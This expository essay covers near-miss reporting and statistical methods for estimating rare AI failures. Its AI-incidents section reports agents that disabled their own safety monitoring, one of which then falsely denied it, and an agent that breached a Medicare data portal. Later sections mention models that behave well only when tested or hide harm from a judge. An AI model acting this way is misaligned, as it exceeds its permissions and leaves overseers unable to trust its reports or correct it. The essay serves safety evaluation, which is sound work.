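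Reports are also lost because people fear punishment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from use in court. American aviation has dealt with this problem better than most industries. Since 1975, pilots, controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs because it doesn't regulate airlines. NASA staff remove identifying details, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which does regulate airlines, can't use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports.

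NASA warns users of the database not to treat those reports as a measure of how common a problem is. The reports are voluntary, so they aren't a random sample of what happens in the air, and the number of reports on a problem is at best a lower limit on how often it occurs. A hundred reports of pilots misreading one chart are a good reason to redraw it, but they don't show that pilots misread it more often than they misread a chart with ten reports.

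Reports that arrive can still be put in the wrong category or in none. When America's road-safety regulator left it unclear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety. One later recalled vehicles for those same defects. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, which makes the resulting reports hard to combine.

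These losses compound. If each of the four steps loses half of the near misses that reach it, only about 6% end up in the dataset. If a safety campaign then raises the share of people willing to report from 50% to 80%, the number of reports rises by 60% even though the danger hasn't changed. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, because there may be fewer near misses or more staff may be afraid to report them.

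Analysts can estimate how many events went unreported by comparing two sources that overlap. Suppose pilots report 60 events, controllers report 50, and 30 of these are the same events. The controllers reported half of the pilots' events, so if the two groups report independently, the controllers' 50 are about half of all events. The total is then about 100, of which about 20 went unreported. But both groups tend to report alarming events, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

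Reporting can be nearly complete for some events. In the longer 2025 version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft get into the aviation regulator's records. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Unlike a misheard instruction, a bird strike often leaves physical evidence, such as a dent or a carcass.

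Copying the rules of a good system doesn't guarantee reports. The Federal Railroad Administration modelled a confidential reporting system on aviation's and had NASA run it too, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Its booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings in each joint were meant to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold rubber springs back into shape slowly. At 31°F (−0.6°C) one joint failed to seal, and burning gas escaped through the side of the booster.

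The shuttle's boosters normally came down by parachute and engineers inspected them, so the programme had an unusually good record of partial failures. The Challenger disaster happened on the 25th shuttle launch. The boosters from one of the 24 earlier flights had sunk, which left 23 flights to inspect, and seven of these had problems at the joints between booster segments.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. A textbook *Case study* of the disaster reproduces a plot that influenced the discussion. The plot showed only the flights with problems, because the engineers thought the others gave no information about the effect of temperature. The two flights with the most incidents were the coldest, at 53°F, and the warmest on the plot, at 75°F, so no trend was visible.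 The table includes the flights left out of the plot.

| Temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with joint problems |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–75°F | 4 | 1 |
| 76–81°F | 5 | 0 |

All four shuttle flights below 65°F had problems, compared with three of the 19 above it (16%). The plot left out the flights without problems, so the problems looked almost evenly split between cold and warm weather. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with problems would be only 1 in 253. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the 65°F dividing line was chosen after looking at the results.

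Logistic regression needs no dividing line. It assumes that each degree changes the logarithm of the odds by the same amount. Let p be the chance that a flight has a joint problem and T the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The best fit to the 23 flights is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 15.04 − 0.232 × T

Each one-degree drop in temperature raises the odds of a problem by about 26%. The chance of a problem is 9% at 75°F, 94% at 53°F and over 99.9% at 31°F. But the 95% confidence interval at 31°F runs from about 48% to almost 100%, and even that range holds only if the curve keeps its shape for 22 degrees below the coldest flight.

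None of the damaged joints had caused a disaster, but in 1989 three statisticians used the flight data to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. Their estimate was at least 13% at 31°F, and at least 2% if the launch had waited for 60°F. Averaging over the uncertainty in the 31°F estimate raised it to at least 16%. The record of 24 flights without a catastrophe gives only an upper bound of about 12% per flight. That bound is the same at any temperature, and only the partial failures showed that cold raised the risk.

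Edward Tufte, a specialist in displaying data, argued in *Visual Explanations* that a plot of all the flights would have stopped the launch, and he blamed the Morton Thiokol engineers for not drawing it. Their defenders, including Roger Boisjoly, who was one of them, reply that Tufte misdescribes what the engineers knew. The engineers had tried to get the temperatures of the earlier launches but hadn't received them, so they couldn't have drawn Tufte's plot that night. The plot also puts the calculated temperature of the rings and the temperature of the air on one axis, as if they were the same thing.

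The engineers were worried specifically about blow-by, in which hot gas gets past a ring before it seals. Tufte's damage score combines blow-by with erosion and heating. On the 53°F flight, blow-by left black soot along an arc of 80 degrees on one joint and 110 degrees on another. On the 75°F flight, the soot was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees. Someone who had seen the soot from both flights would not have considered the warm flight a counterexample to the danger of cold.

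The engineers also had test results. When they compressed a ring between two plates and moved the plates apart, the ring stayed in contact at 100°F but lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. However, the seals had held in four full-size motors fired on the ground at 47°F to 50°F, so the evidence was mixed.

Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but no one disputes that the engineers recommended against the launch. NASA asked Morton Thiokol to reconsider, and the company's managers then approved the flight over their engineers' objections. The burden of proof seems to have shifted during the evening, so that the engineers had to show that the launch would fail. Near misses can almost never prove that, because the system survived every one of them.

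### When an escape makes people bolder

Tinsley, a management researcher at Georgetown University, says people fail to learn from near misses partly because of bad leadership and partly because of more basic psychology. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied the psychology with students and with NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Their ratings were similar for the near miss and the success, but significantly different for the failure.

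In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew about an earlier near miss tended to choose the riskier one. They felt less at risk, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

Becoming somewhat bolder after an escape isn't always a mistake. Suppose a resident thinks their house is equally likely to be in a high-risk or a low-risk area. In the high-risk area, a storm damages the house 40% of the time and narrowly misses it 30% of the time. In the low-risk area, those figures are 10% and 5%. The table shows what the resident should believe after one storm.

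| What the resident knows | Chance that the area is high-risk | Chance of damage in the next storm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% |
| The storm did no damage | 40% | 22% |
| It did no damage and nothing came close | 26% | 18% |
| It did no damage but a tree just missed the house | 86% | 36% |

Someone who hears only that the house is undamaged should worry slightly less, but if they also hear about the tree, they should worry more. Classifying the near miss in the last row with the second row is a mistake because it discards the information about the hazard.

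Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the way a near miss is described can make people more or less cautious. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. This held for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, among people with differing levels of expertise. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports related work in which risk professionals as well as the public behaved less protectively after a near miss.

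In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if it seems to show that the system can cope, and "vulnerable" if it shows how close the system came to failing. The same event can be either. If a chance pattern of trees stops a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may conclude that the trees protect it or that the next slide could come through. Dillon thinks a near miss changes how dangerous an event feels more than how likely people think it is, so repeating the official probability may have little effect.

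The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. Much of this research asks people what they would do in imagined situations. Dillon also describes a study of real evacuations in 1996. Many people in South Carolina fled Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. The researchers looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year, and found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions.

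When people read near misses as successes, the mistake affects the data as well as their decisions. They have no reason to report the near misses, and they may take the same risk more often. If they do, exposure rises while the number of recorded warnings falls.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Many safety programmes count minor accidents on the theory that major ones occur in proportion to them. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official who wrote in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. If the ratio were fixed, a company could estimate its chance of a disaster by counting minor injuries such as cut fingers, and reduce that chance by preventing them.

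Later counts found different ratios.

| Source of the count | Serious cases | Lesser cases | Cases without injury or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 major injury | 29 minor injuries | 300 |
| 1.75 million reports from 297 organisations | 1 serious or major accident | 10 minor injuries and 30 cases of property damage | 600 |
| British safety regulator, 1993 | 1 injury with over three days' absence | 7 first-aid injuries | 189 |
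| Reports in one hospital study | Under 1% with major harm | 18% with minor or temporary harm | 82% |

Some of the variation comes from definitions, since an injury that keeps someone at home for four days is much more common than a death. Differences in reporting add to it, because a minor event like a stumble is much more likely to go unreported than an amputation. Harmless events greatly outnumber serious ones in all four counts, but none shows that the ratio stays the same when a company changes its behaviour.

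Reducing minor accidents won't make major ones less likely if the two have different causes. Suppose an oil rig has 1,000 slips and falls a year, of which 1 in 10,000 is fatal, and five dangerous surges of pressure in the well, of which 1 in 50 ends in a blowout. On average, the rig would have one fatal fall and one blowout every ten years. Better boots that halve the slips and falls would cut total incidents by almost half but leave the chance of a blowout, which could kill the whole crew, unchanged.

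The Deepwater Horizon rig had a low injury rate, the usual measure of safety, when it exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. According to Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)*, executives from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept someone off work. Process Engineering's *BP 'slipped and tripped' to Macondo disaster* reports that the US Chemical Safety Board found both companies had concentrated on worker injury rates and neglected the safety of the drilling process. An investigator compared the case with the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Two disasters are too few to show how often low injury rates coincide with high catastrophic risk, but they are enough to refute a universal ratio between the two.

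A weaker version of Heinrich's claim is still reasonable. Wei and Heim cite evidence that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events, as one would expect if both have the same cause. It therefore makes sense to monitor the risk of blowouts by counting pressure surges, but not sprained ankles. Fitting a curve from near misses to crashes also relies on the two having the same cause.

### AI incidents

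Public records of AI failures mostly cover those that caused harm. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, largely news stories, and its editors decide what to include. Near misses seldom make the news. If a permission check stops an AI agent from deleting a company's files, the only record may be a line in a log that nobody outside the company can read. Wei and Heim note that most of the database's leading contributors come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

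One paper compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and healthcare, and found that eight had more than independent databases. Mandatory reporting generally covered severe harm, while near-miss reporting was usually voluntary. The paper suggests separate systems for learning and for holding companies to account, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to someone who may fine them.

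Whether aviation's system would work for AI is unclear. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which investigators might need. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes depend on trade unions, and the AI industry has almost none. General-purpose models can also cause harm in any sector, so the people who see a failure may have no connection with one another or with the developer. Wei and Heim didn't weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, so they leave open whether another policy would achieve more.

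They found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. Chinese providers must report illegal content even if it has hurt no one, but that duty concerns legality, not accidents. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which it defines as events that lead to outcomes such as death, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, so near misses don't count.

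California's law, SB-53, comes closer because it requires developers to report one kind of near miss. Most of its reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer still has to notice the deception and judge how serious it was.

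OpenAI has published some of its own cases of agents misbehaving. Fortune, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026), counted 19, most of them from May or June. Like aviation's reports, they are valuable because each describes a way things can go wrong. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and the 19 cases can't give a harm rate without the total number of agent runs. The cluster in May and June could reflect worse behaviour, more use, closer monitoring or the time it takes to prepare a case for publication.

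Near misses can also take months to be reported. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, with direct effects that the prime minister called minor. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the government didn't hear of it until September. Anyone who judged the agents in August by what the government knew would have counted those months as free of incidents.

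Some failures damage the records that would reveal them. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI found out about these two cases, but an agent that disabled its monitor more thoroughly would leave an empty log, and the company would have to discover the near miss some other way.

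## Estimating rare failures by sampling them on purpose

Near misses come by chance, and somebody has to notice and report them. An engineer who can run a system at will can instead make it fail more often than it normally would, count the failures, and work out how often it would have failed without the interference. A clean record gives only an upper bound on the harm rate, but this approach can estimate the rate itself. The engineer has to say exactly what counts as a failure and which inputs the system will receive.

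### The cost of plain sampling

The obvious way to measure a failure probability p is to run the system n times and divide the number of failures by n. There will be about np failures, and that number typically varies by about √(np) from one batch of runs to the next. The relative error, meaning the typical error as a fraction of the true value, is therefore

relative error ≈ √(np) / np = 1 / √(np)

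Estimating a failure probability with a relative error of 10% requires observing about 100 failures. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million trials. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a probability of 1 in a billion requires about 100 billion trials. At one trial a second, those would take more than 3,000 years.

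### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws cases from a distribution in which failures are common, then reweights them to recover their true probability. Let p(x) be the probability that the system produces output x in ordinary use, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Let q(x) be the probability of x under a second distribution, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, so

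P(failure) = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal, in which each failure counts as its weight, p(x)/q(x), instead of 1. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that can happen in ordinary use.

Suppose an AI agent asked to tidy a folder deletes a database in 10 of every 100,000 runs, 2 because it misreads a file name and 8 because it follows a faulty link. An engineer alters the agent so that it misreads the name in 10% of runs and follows the link in 40%. Both mistakes are now 5,000 times as common, so the engineer gives each failure a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. In 1,000 runs the altered agent fails about 500 times, so the estimated failure rate of the original agent is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Estimating that rate with a relative error of 10% takes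 about 100 runs of the altered agent, instead of a million runs of the original.

A real engineer wouldn't know those probabilities beforehand, but can still calculate the weights for a language model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. An answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

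### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this to elicitation probability, the probability that a model produces a specified bad output in response to one fixed query. They took 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without tricks to get round the model's safeguards. For each query, they first collected one answer, with the model always choosing its most probable next token, and then 10,000 answers drawn at random from the model's probabilities. A separate model trained as a judge decided which answers were harmful.

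| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Testing with one answer per query would make Llama-3.1-8B appear to refuse almost everything it should. Small samples can also rank models incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had sampled about 1,000 answers per query, and to more queries after that.

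Some of the answers flagged as harmful may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. But the judge flagged nothing for 82% of the queries put to Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate on that model's answers can't be much above 1 in 50,000. Unless it makes many more mistakes on Llama's answers, false alarms explain only a small part of the 74%.

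To estimate the probabilities with less computation, Angell and colleagues made a less safe version of each model, sampled answers from it and reweighted them. If the version is only slightly less safe, it produces too few harmful answers for a reliable estimate. Making it much less safe produces plenty, but they differ more from the original's answers, so their weights vary widely and the estimate becomes erratic. The researchers used a tenth of the queries to choose a version in between.

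The reweighted estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested with 20 harmless but leading queries. It saved more samples on flattery, the rarer of the two.

The comparison is weakest for very rare failures, where the method is most useful. When a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, ordinary sampling finds only about one in 10,000 answers, so the reference figure is very rough. The researchers also left out queries for which ordinary sampling had found no harm. The agreement between the two methods is therefore good evidence for probabilities down to roughly 1 in 10,000, but the comparison doesn't test the most extreme estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one query to Phi-4.

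### A kind of failure that the sampler misses

The sampler has to produce the right mixture of failures as well as make them common. Suppose the engineer alters the tidying agent differently, so that it misreads the file name in half of all runs but follows the faulty link in only 1 in 10,000. The agent still fails half the time, but almost none of those failures involve the link.

| | Both mistakes amplified equally | Mostly the misread name amplified |
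|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent misreads the name | 10% | 50% |
| Runs in which it follows the link | 40% | 0.01% |
| Weight of a misread name | 0.0002 | 0.00004 |
| Weight of a followed link | 0.0002 | 0.8 |
| Runs needed for a 10% relative error | 100 | About 640,000 |

In 1,000 runs of the second version, there is a 90% chance that the agent never follows the link. The estimate is then about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true value. If the agent follows the link once, that run has a weight of 0.8, and the estimate rises to about 82 in 100,000, about eight times the true value. The estimate is unbiased because these errors cancel out on average, but an engineer who runs the test once will almost certainly get a badly wrong answer.

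They can't detect the problem from the usual result. They have seen about 500 failures, all with the same weight. The effective sample size, a standard check of how evenly the weight is spread over the samples, would therefore be perfect.

Yang and colleagues separate the two sources of error with a formula. Let μ be the true failure probability, N the number of samples, and r the fraction of the proposal's samples that are failures. The variance of the estimate is

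(μ² / N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

where χ² measures how far the proposal's mixture of failures differs from the real one. The term (1 − r)/r is about 1 for both versions of the agent, because both fail in half of all runs. But χ² is zero for the even version and about 3,200 for the lopsided one. Engineers can't reliably measure χ² from their own samples, because its largest contributions come from the very failures that the sampler hardly ever produces.

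The problem is worse for language models because a harmful answer can take very many forms, and the weight of each is a product over all its tokens. If the altered model gives each of 50 tokens a probability that is too low by a factor of 1.2, the weight of the answer is too large by a factor of about 9,000.

Yang and colleagues' own method trains a copy of the model to produce the failure more often, and penalises it for differing too much from the original. To test such a method, they needed extremely rare events with a known probability. They mostly used the appearance of a particular token anywhere in the model's output. A language model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every step. The researchers could therefore add up the particular token's probabilities over each ordinary run, stopping if it appeared. The average of these sums gives the chance that the token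 ever appears, so they could accurately measure a probability of 1 in a billion without seeing the event.

They tested more than 300 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For single tokens with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true value. That margin is wide, but the estimates are still accurate enough to tell 1 in a million from 1 in a billion.

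The method still depends on the reward used in training. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the engineer might reward the copy for issuing delete commands. Many of its attempts will fail for lack of permission, which wastes samples but does no other damage. Rewarding only one particular delete command would be much worse, because the copy would learn to neglect the others, and the penalty for straying can't bring them back.

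Methods that learn from examples of the failure, such as Angell and colleagues', need those examples first. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a random walk that changes an answer a little at a time and favours changes that raise a chosen score. When Yang and colleagues tried this on their own events, the walk found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Small changes rarely lead from an ordinary answer to an isolated group of bad ones.

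### Multilevel splitting

An engineer can also approach a rare failure in stages. Suppose that a simulator of air traffic produces a collision once in a billion flights, and that the engineer scores each flight by how close two aircraft come. They choose nine increasingly strict distances, the last of which is a collision. The probability of a collision is then a product:

P(collision) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(level 9 | level 8)

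where the vertical bar means "given". If each factor is about one in ten, the product is one in a billion.

The engineer runs 1,000 random flights and keeps the 100 closest encounters, the widest of which sets the first distance. They copy these until there are 1,000 flights again, then make small random changes to each copy, such as a different wind, and reject any change that takes the aircraft back outside the first distance. The closest tenth of the new flights set the second distance, and the process repeats. This method, called multilevel splitting, uses the same product as the overheating chemical batches in the last section, but the engineer produces the near misses on purpose and measures every factor.

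If the altered copies behaved like independent samples, reaching a 10% relative error would take about 8,100 flights at each level, or 73,000 in all, instead of 100 billion. The actual number is higher because copies of the same flight resemble each other until the engineer has changed each one many times.

Splitting needs a score that rises gradually on the way to the failure. If most real collisions come from a sudden autopilot fault that steers one aircraft into the path of another, there may be no series of closer and closer encounters to follow. The copies will gather around collisions caused by wind and timing, and the estimate will leave out those caused by the fault.

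*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied splitting to ten models with public weights and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reweighting requires the probability of every token, which a commercial developer may not reveal, but splitting needs only the answers. The failures studied were extremely long answers and, for the ten public models, endless repetition, both of which waste computing power. Length and repetition are easy to score by degree, and the method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of severe cases. Scoring progress towards deleting a database or helping with a weapon would be much harder.

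### From small transformers to internal activations

Much of this work builds on Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a study from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. They defined low probability estimation as follows. Given a model M, a formally stated distribution of inputs D, and a yes-or-no property C of the output, estimate

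P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x is drawn from D

when the probability is too small for random sampling. Here the chance lies in the input. The model always picks its most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output.

Wu and Hilton used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with only one, two or four layers. The inputs were strings of tokens chosen at random from one kind, such as English words or hexadecimal digits. A "failure" meant the model chose a particular token next. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and picked target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then tested how well each method estimated these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

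Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that produced the target token. Another, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), instead recorded the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally, just before the model chose a token. It split each of the 65,536 recordings into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which gave 4.3 billion artificial recordings. The estimate was the fraction of these that would lead to the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate than QLD, but both did better than plain sampling.

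The researchers remained interested in methods that don't search for triggers, because some triggers are practically impossible to find. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it. No search will find an input that gives a chosen code, but the codes behave as if they were random, so the probability of getting that code is easy to calculate.

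Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and targets and found that, for the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had used a measure of error that is undefined at zero, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu replaced the measure with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Without the adjustment, the search methods did much worse on average than QLD, which had also benefited from a bug fix.

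They also introduced a splitting method that works on activations instead of text. Changing one word can alter a model's behaviour abruptly, but activations are numbers that can be changed by small amounts. The method keeps 2,000 sets of activations and scores each by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the most likely other token. At each level, it replaces the lowest-scoring sets with copies of the rest and moves the copies in small random steps, until the target token is the most likely.

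The choice between splitting and QLD depends on the penalty for underestimates. The table gives each method's average loss, where lower is better. Losses can be compared only under the same penalty.

| Model | QLD, roughly equal penalties | Splitting, roughly equal penalties | QLD, underestimates penalised more | Splitting, underestimates penalised more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
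| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting is closer to the truth on the whole but occasionally gives an estimate that is thousands of times too low. The heavier penalty is close to Wu and Hilton's measure, which is

truth/estimate − ln(truth/estimate) − 1

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. When the error is a factor of 1,000, the losses are 5.9 and 992, so a few severe underestimates can outweigh hundreds of good results. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer QLD for that reason. Splitting might be better for choosing which of a hundred possible faults to investigate first, although each estimate takes 300 to 400 times as long as with QLD.

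The advantage of splitting under equal penalties is also less certain than it appears in the table. At a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four examples, so the estimate treated as the true value has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the fewest examples, splitting no longer beat QLD in every case.

The method's severe underestimates are another case of a sampler missing part of the danger. The method requires an assumption about how often extreme activations occur. Parulekar and Liu varied that assumption for 12 tokens in the two-layer model, using random hexadecimal input. With a normal distribution, in which extremes are very rare, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With the distribution they used in the main experiments, which allows more extremes, only one was that low. In a separate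 check, five runs for the same token usually gave nearly the same answer, whether or not it was right, so repeating a run usually won't expose the error.

When activations are sampled instead of text, some of those that produce the target token may not correspond to any input a person could type. Parulekar and Liu therefore regard their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certification that a model is safe.

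### Estimating without samples

The Alignment Research Center has since gone further in avoiding search. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, including Hilton, 2026) estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes its average, its spread and the relationships between its components. At the last layer, this gives an approximate distribution of outputs, including its rare extremes.

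They tested the method on simple networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units each, estimating how often an output would exceed a threshold. The calculation took about as much computing power as 5,695 ordinary samples. With the same computing power, plain sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. The new method had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller, or about 1 in 570,000. It remained better than every alternative they tried down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

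Such an estimate could also be used in training. Ordinary training corrects a network only for mistakes that appear in the samples. Wu and colleagues argue that training on the calculated probability of a catastrophe could teach a network to avoid it even if it never appeared in the samples. They haven't shown this for a dangerous event. Their only training experiment taught a small network to imitate a random one, and their method was slightly less efficient than the ordinary one.

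The main obstacle is that the method can't yet handle the structure that training gives a network's weights. It is accurate for random weights because their statistics are predictable. Depth is also a problem, since the most detailed version of the calculation did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. Researchers must also be able to write down the distribution of the inputs, which is much harder for human conversation than for random numbers.

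### Which failure, on which inputs

All these methods need a rule for recognising failure, and more samples can't correct a bad rule. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and the judge also flags 1 harmless answer in 100,000. Both plain sampling and importance sampling will converge on an estimate of about 11 in a million, which is 11 times the true rate. If the judge instead misses a subtle kind of harm, such as a hidden flaw in code, both will leave that harm out of their estimates. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that their judge wouldn't detect.

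Wu and Hilton suggest that a formal rule can cover complicated failures. For example, an engineer could define buggy code as code in which GPT-4 reports a bug. This makes the probability well defined, but it is the probability that GPT-4 reports a bug, which may differ from the probability that the code has one.

The estimated probability of a harmful answer also depends on how a query is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of their harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, so they checked with ordinary sampling on 100 queries. In 100 attempts each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful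 answer to 11% of the original queries and to 61% of the worst rewordings.

An accurate elicitation probability for one query is therefore a poor guide to the probability for the same question in other words. To estimate the overall harm rate, an engineer has to multiply each query's elicitation probability by its share of the deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs a system receives in real use, and add up the results. If 1 user in 1,000 asked Phi-4 the original question and 1 in 100,000 used the worst rewording, the rewording would still cause about 2,000 times as many harmful answers. Leaving out a rare wording can affect the estimated harm rate more than any error in measuring the common one. Estimates for known queries can also help forecast the risk from queries that nobody has tried yet.

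Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from random numbers with the help of a second language model, so they don't need to describe real users. This makes the prompts reproducible, so developers can compare models under the same conditions. But the results depend on the choice of second model, and the researchers say their probabilities don't measure how common a behaviour is in deployment.

Wu and Hilton propose a more ambitious use of these estimates, for a model that might behave well only when it believes it is being tested. An engineer would choose a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe under it. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident. The engineer would also need an estimator that works even when no search can find an input that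 triggers the catastrophe. The calculation that avoids searching has so far worked only on networks with random weights.

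## Extrapolating from observed events to worse ones

Tail extrapolation can estimate the probability of a failure that has never been observed. This is useful for events such as road crashes, which engineers can't cause on purpose the way they can make a simulated agent fail. The method fits a curve to the most extreme cases on record and uses it to estimate the probability of even more extreme ones. A hydrologist with forty years of river levels can estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood this way. The result can be more informative than the zero-failure bound because it takes into account how close each safe case came to disaster. But it is correct only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the data, an assumption analysts also had to make for Challenger's cold launch.

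### Why extremes follow a few shapes

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If a hydrologist records the highest level a river reaches each month, the highest level of the year is the largest of those twelve figures. If the distribution of the maximum settles into some shape as the periods get longer, then the maximum of several such periods must have a distribution of the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, only three families of distributions have this property, so the shape must belong to one of them, whatever distribution the individual measurements came from.

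The families differ in how quickly higher values become rarer. In the Gumbel family, each time the threshold rises by the same amount, roughly the same fraction of the remaining cases exceeds it. If the river passes 3 metres in one month in 10 and 4 metres in one month in 100, it will pass 5 metres in about one month in 1,000. In the Fréchet family, that fraction grows with each step, so enormous values remain possible. In the reversed Weibull family, it shrinks to zero at a finite limit. A single number, the shape parameter ξ, distinguishes the three families. It is zero for the Gumbel, positive for the Fréchet and negative for the reversed Weibull.

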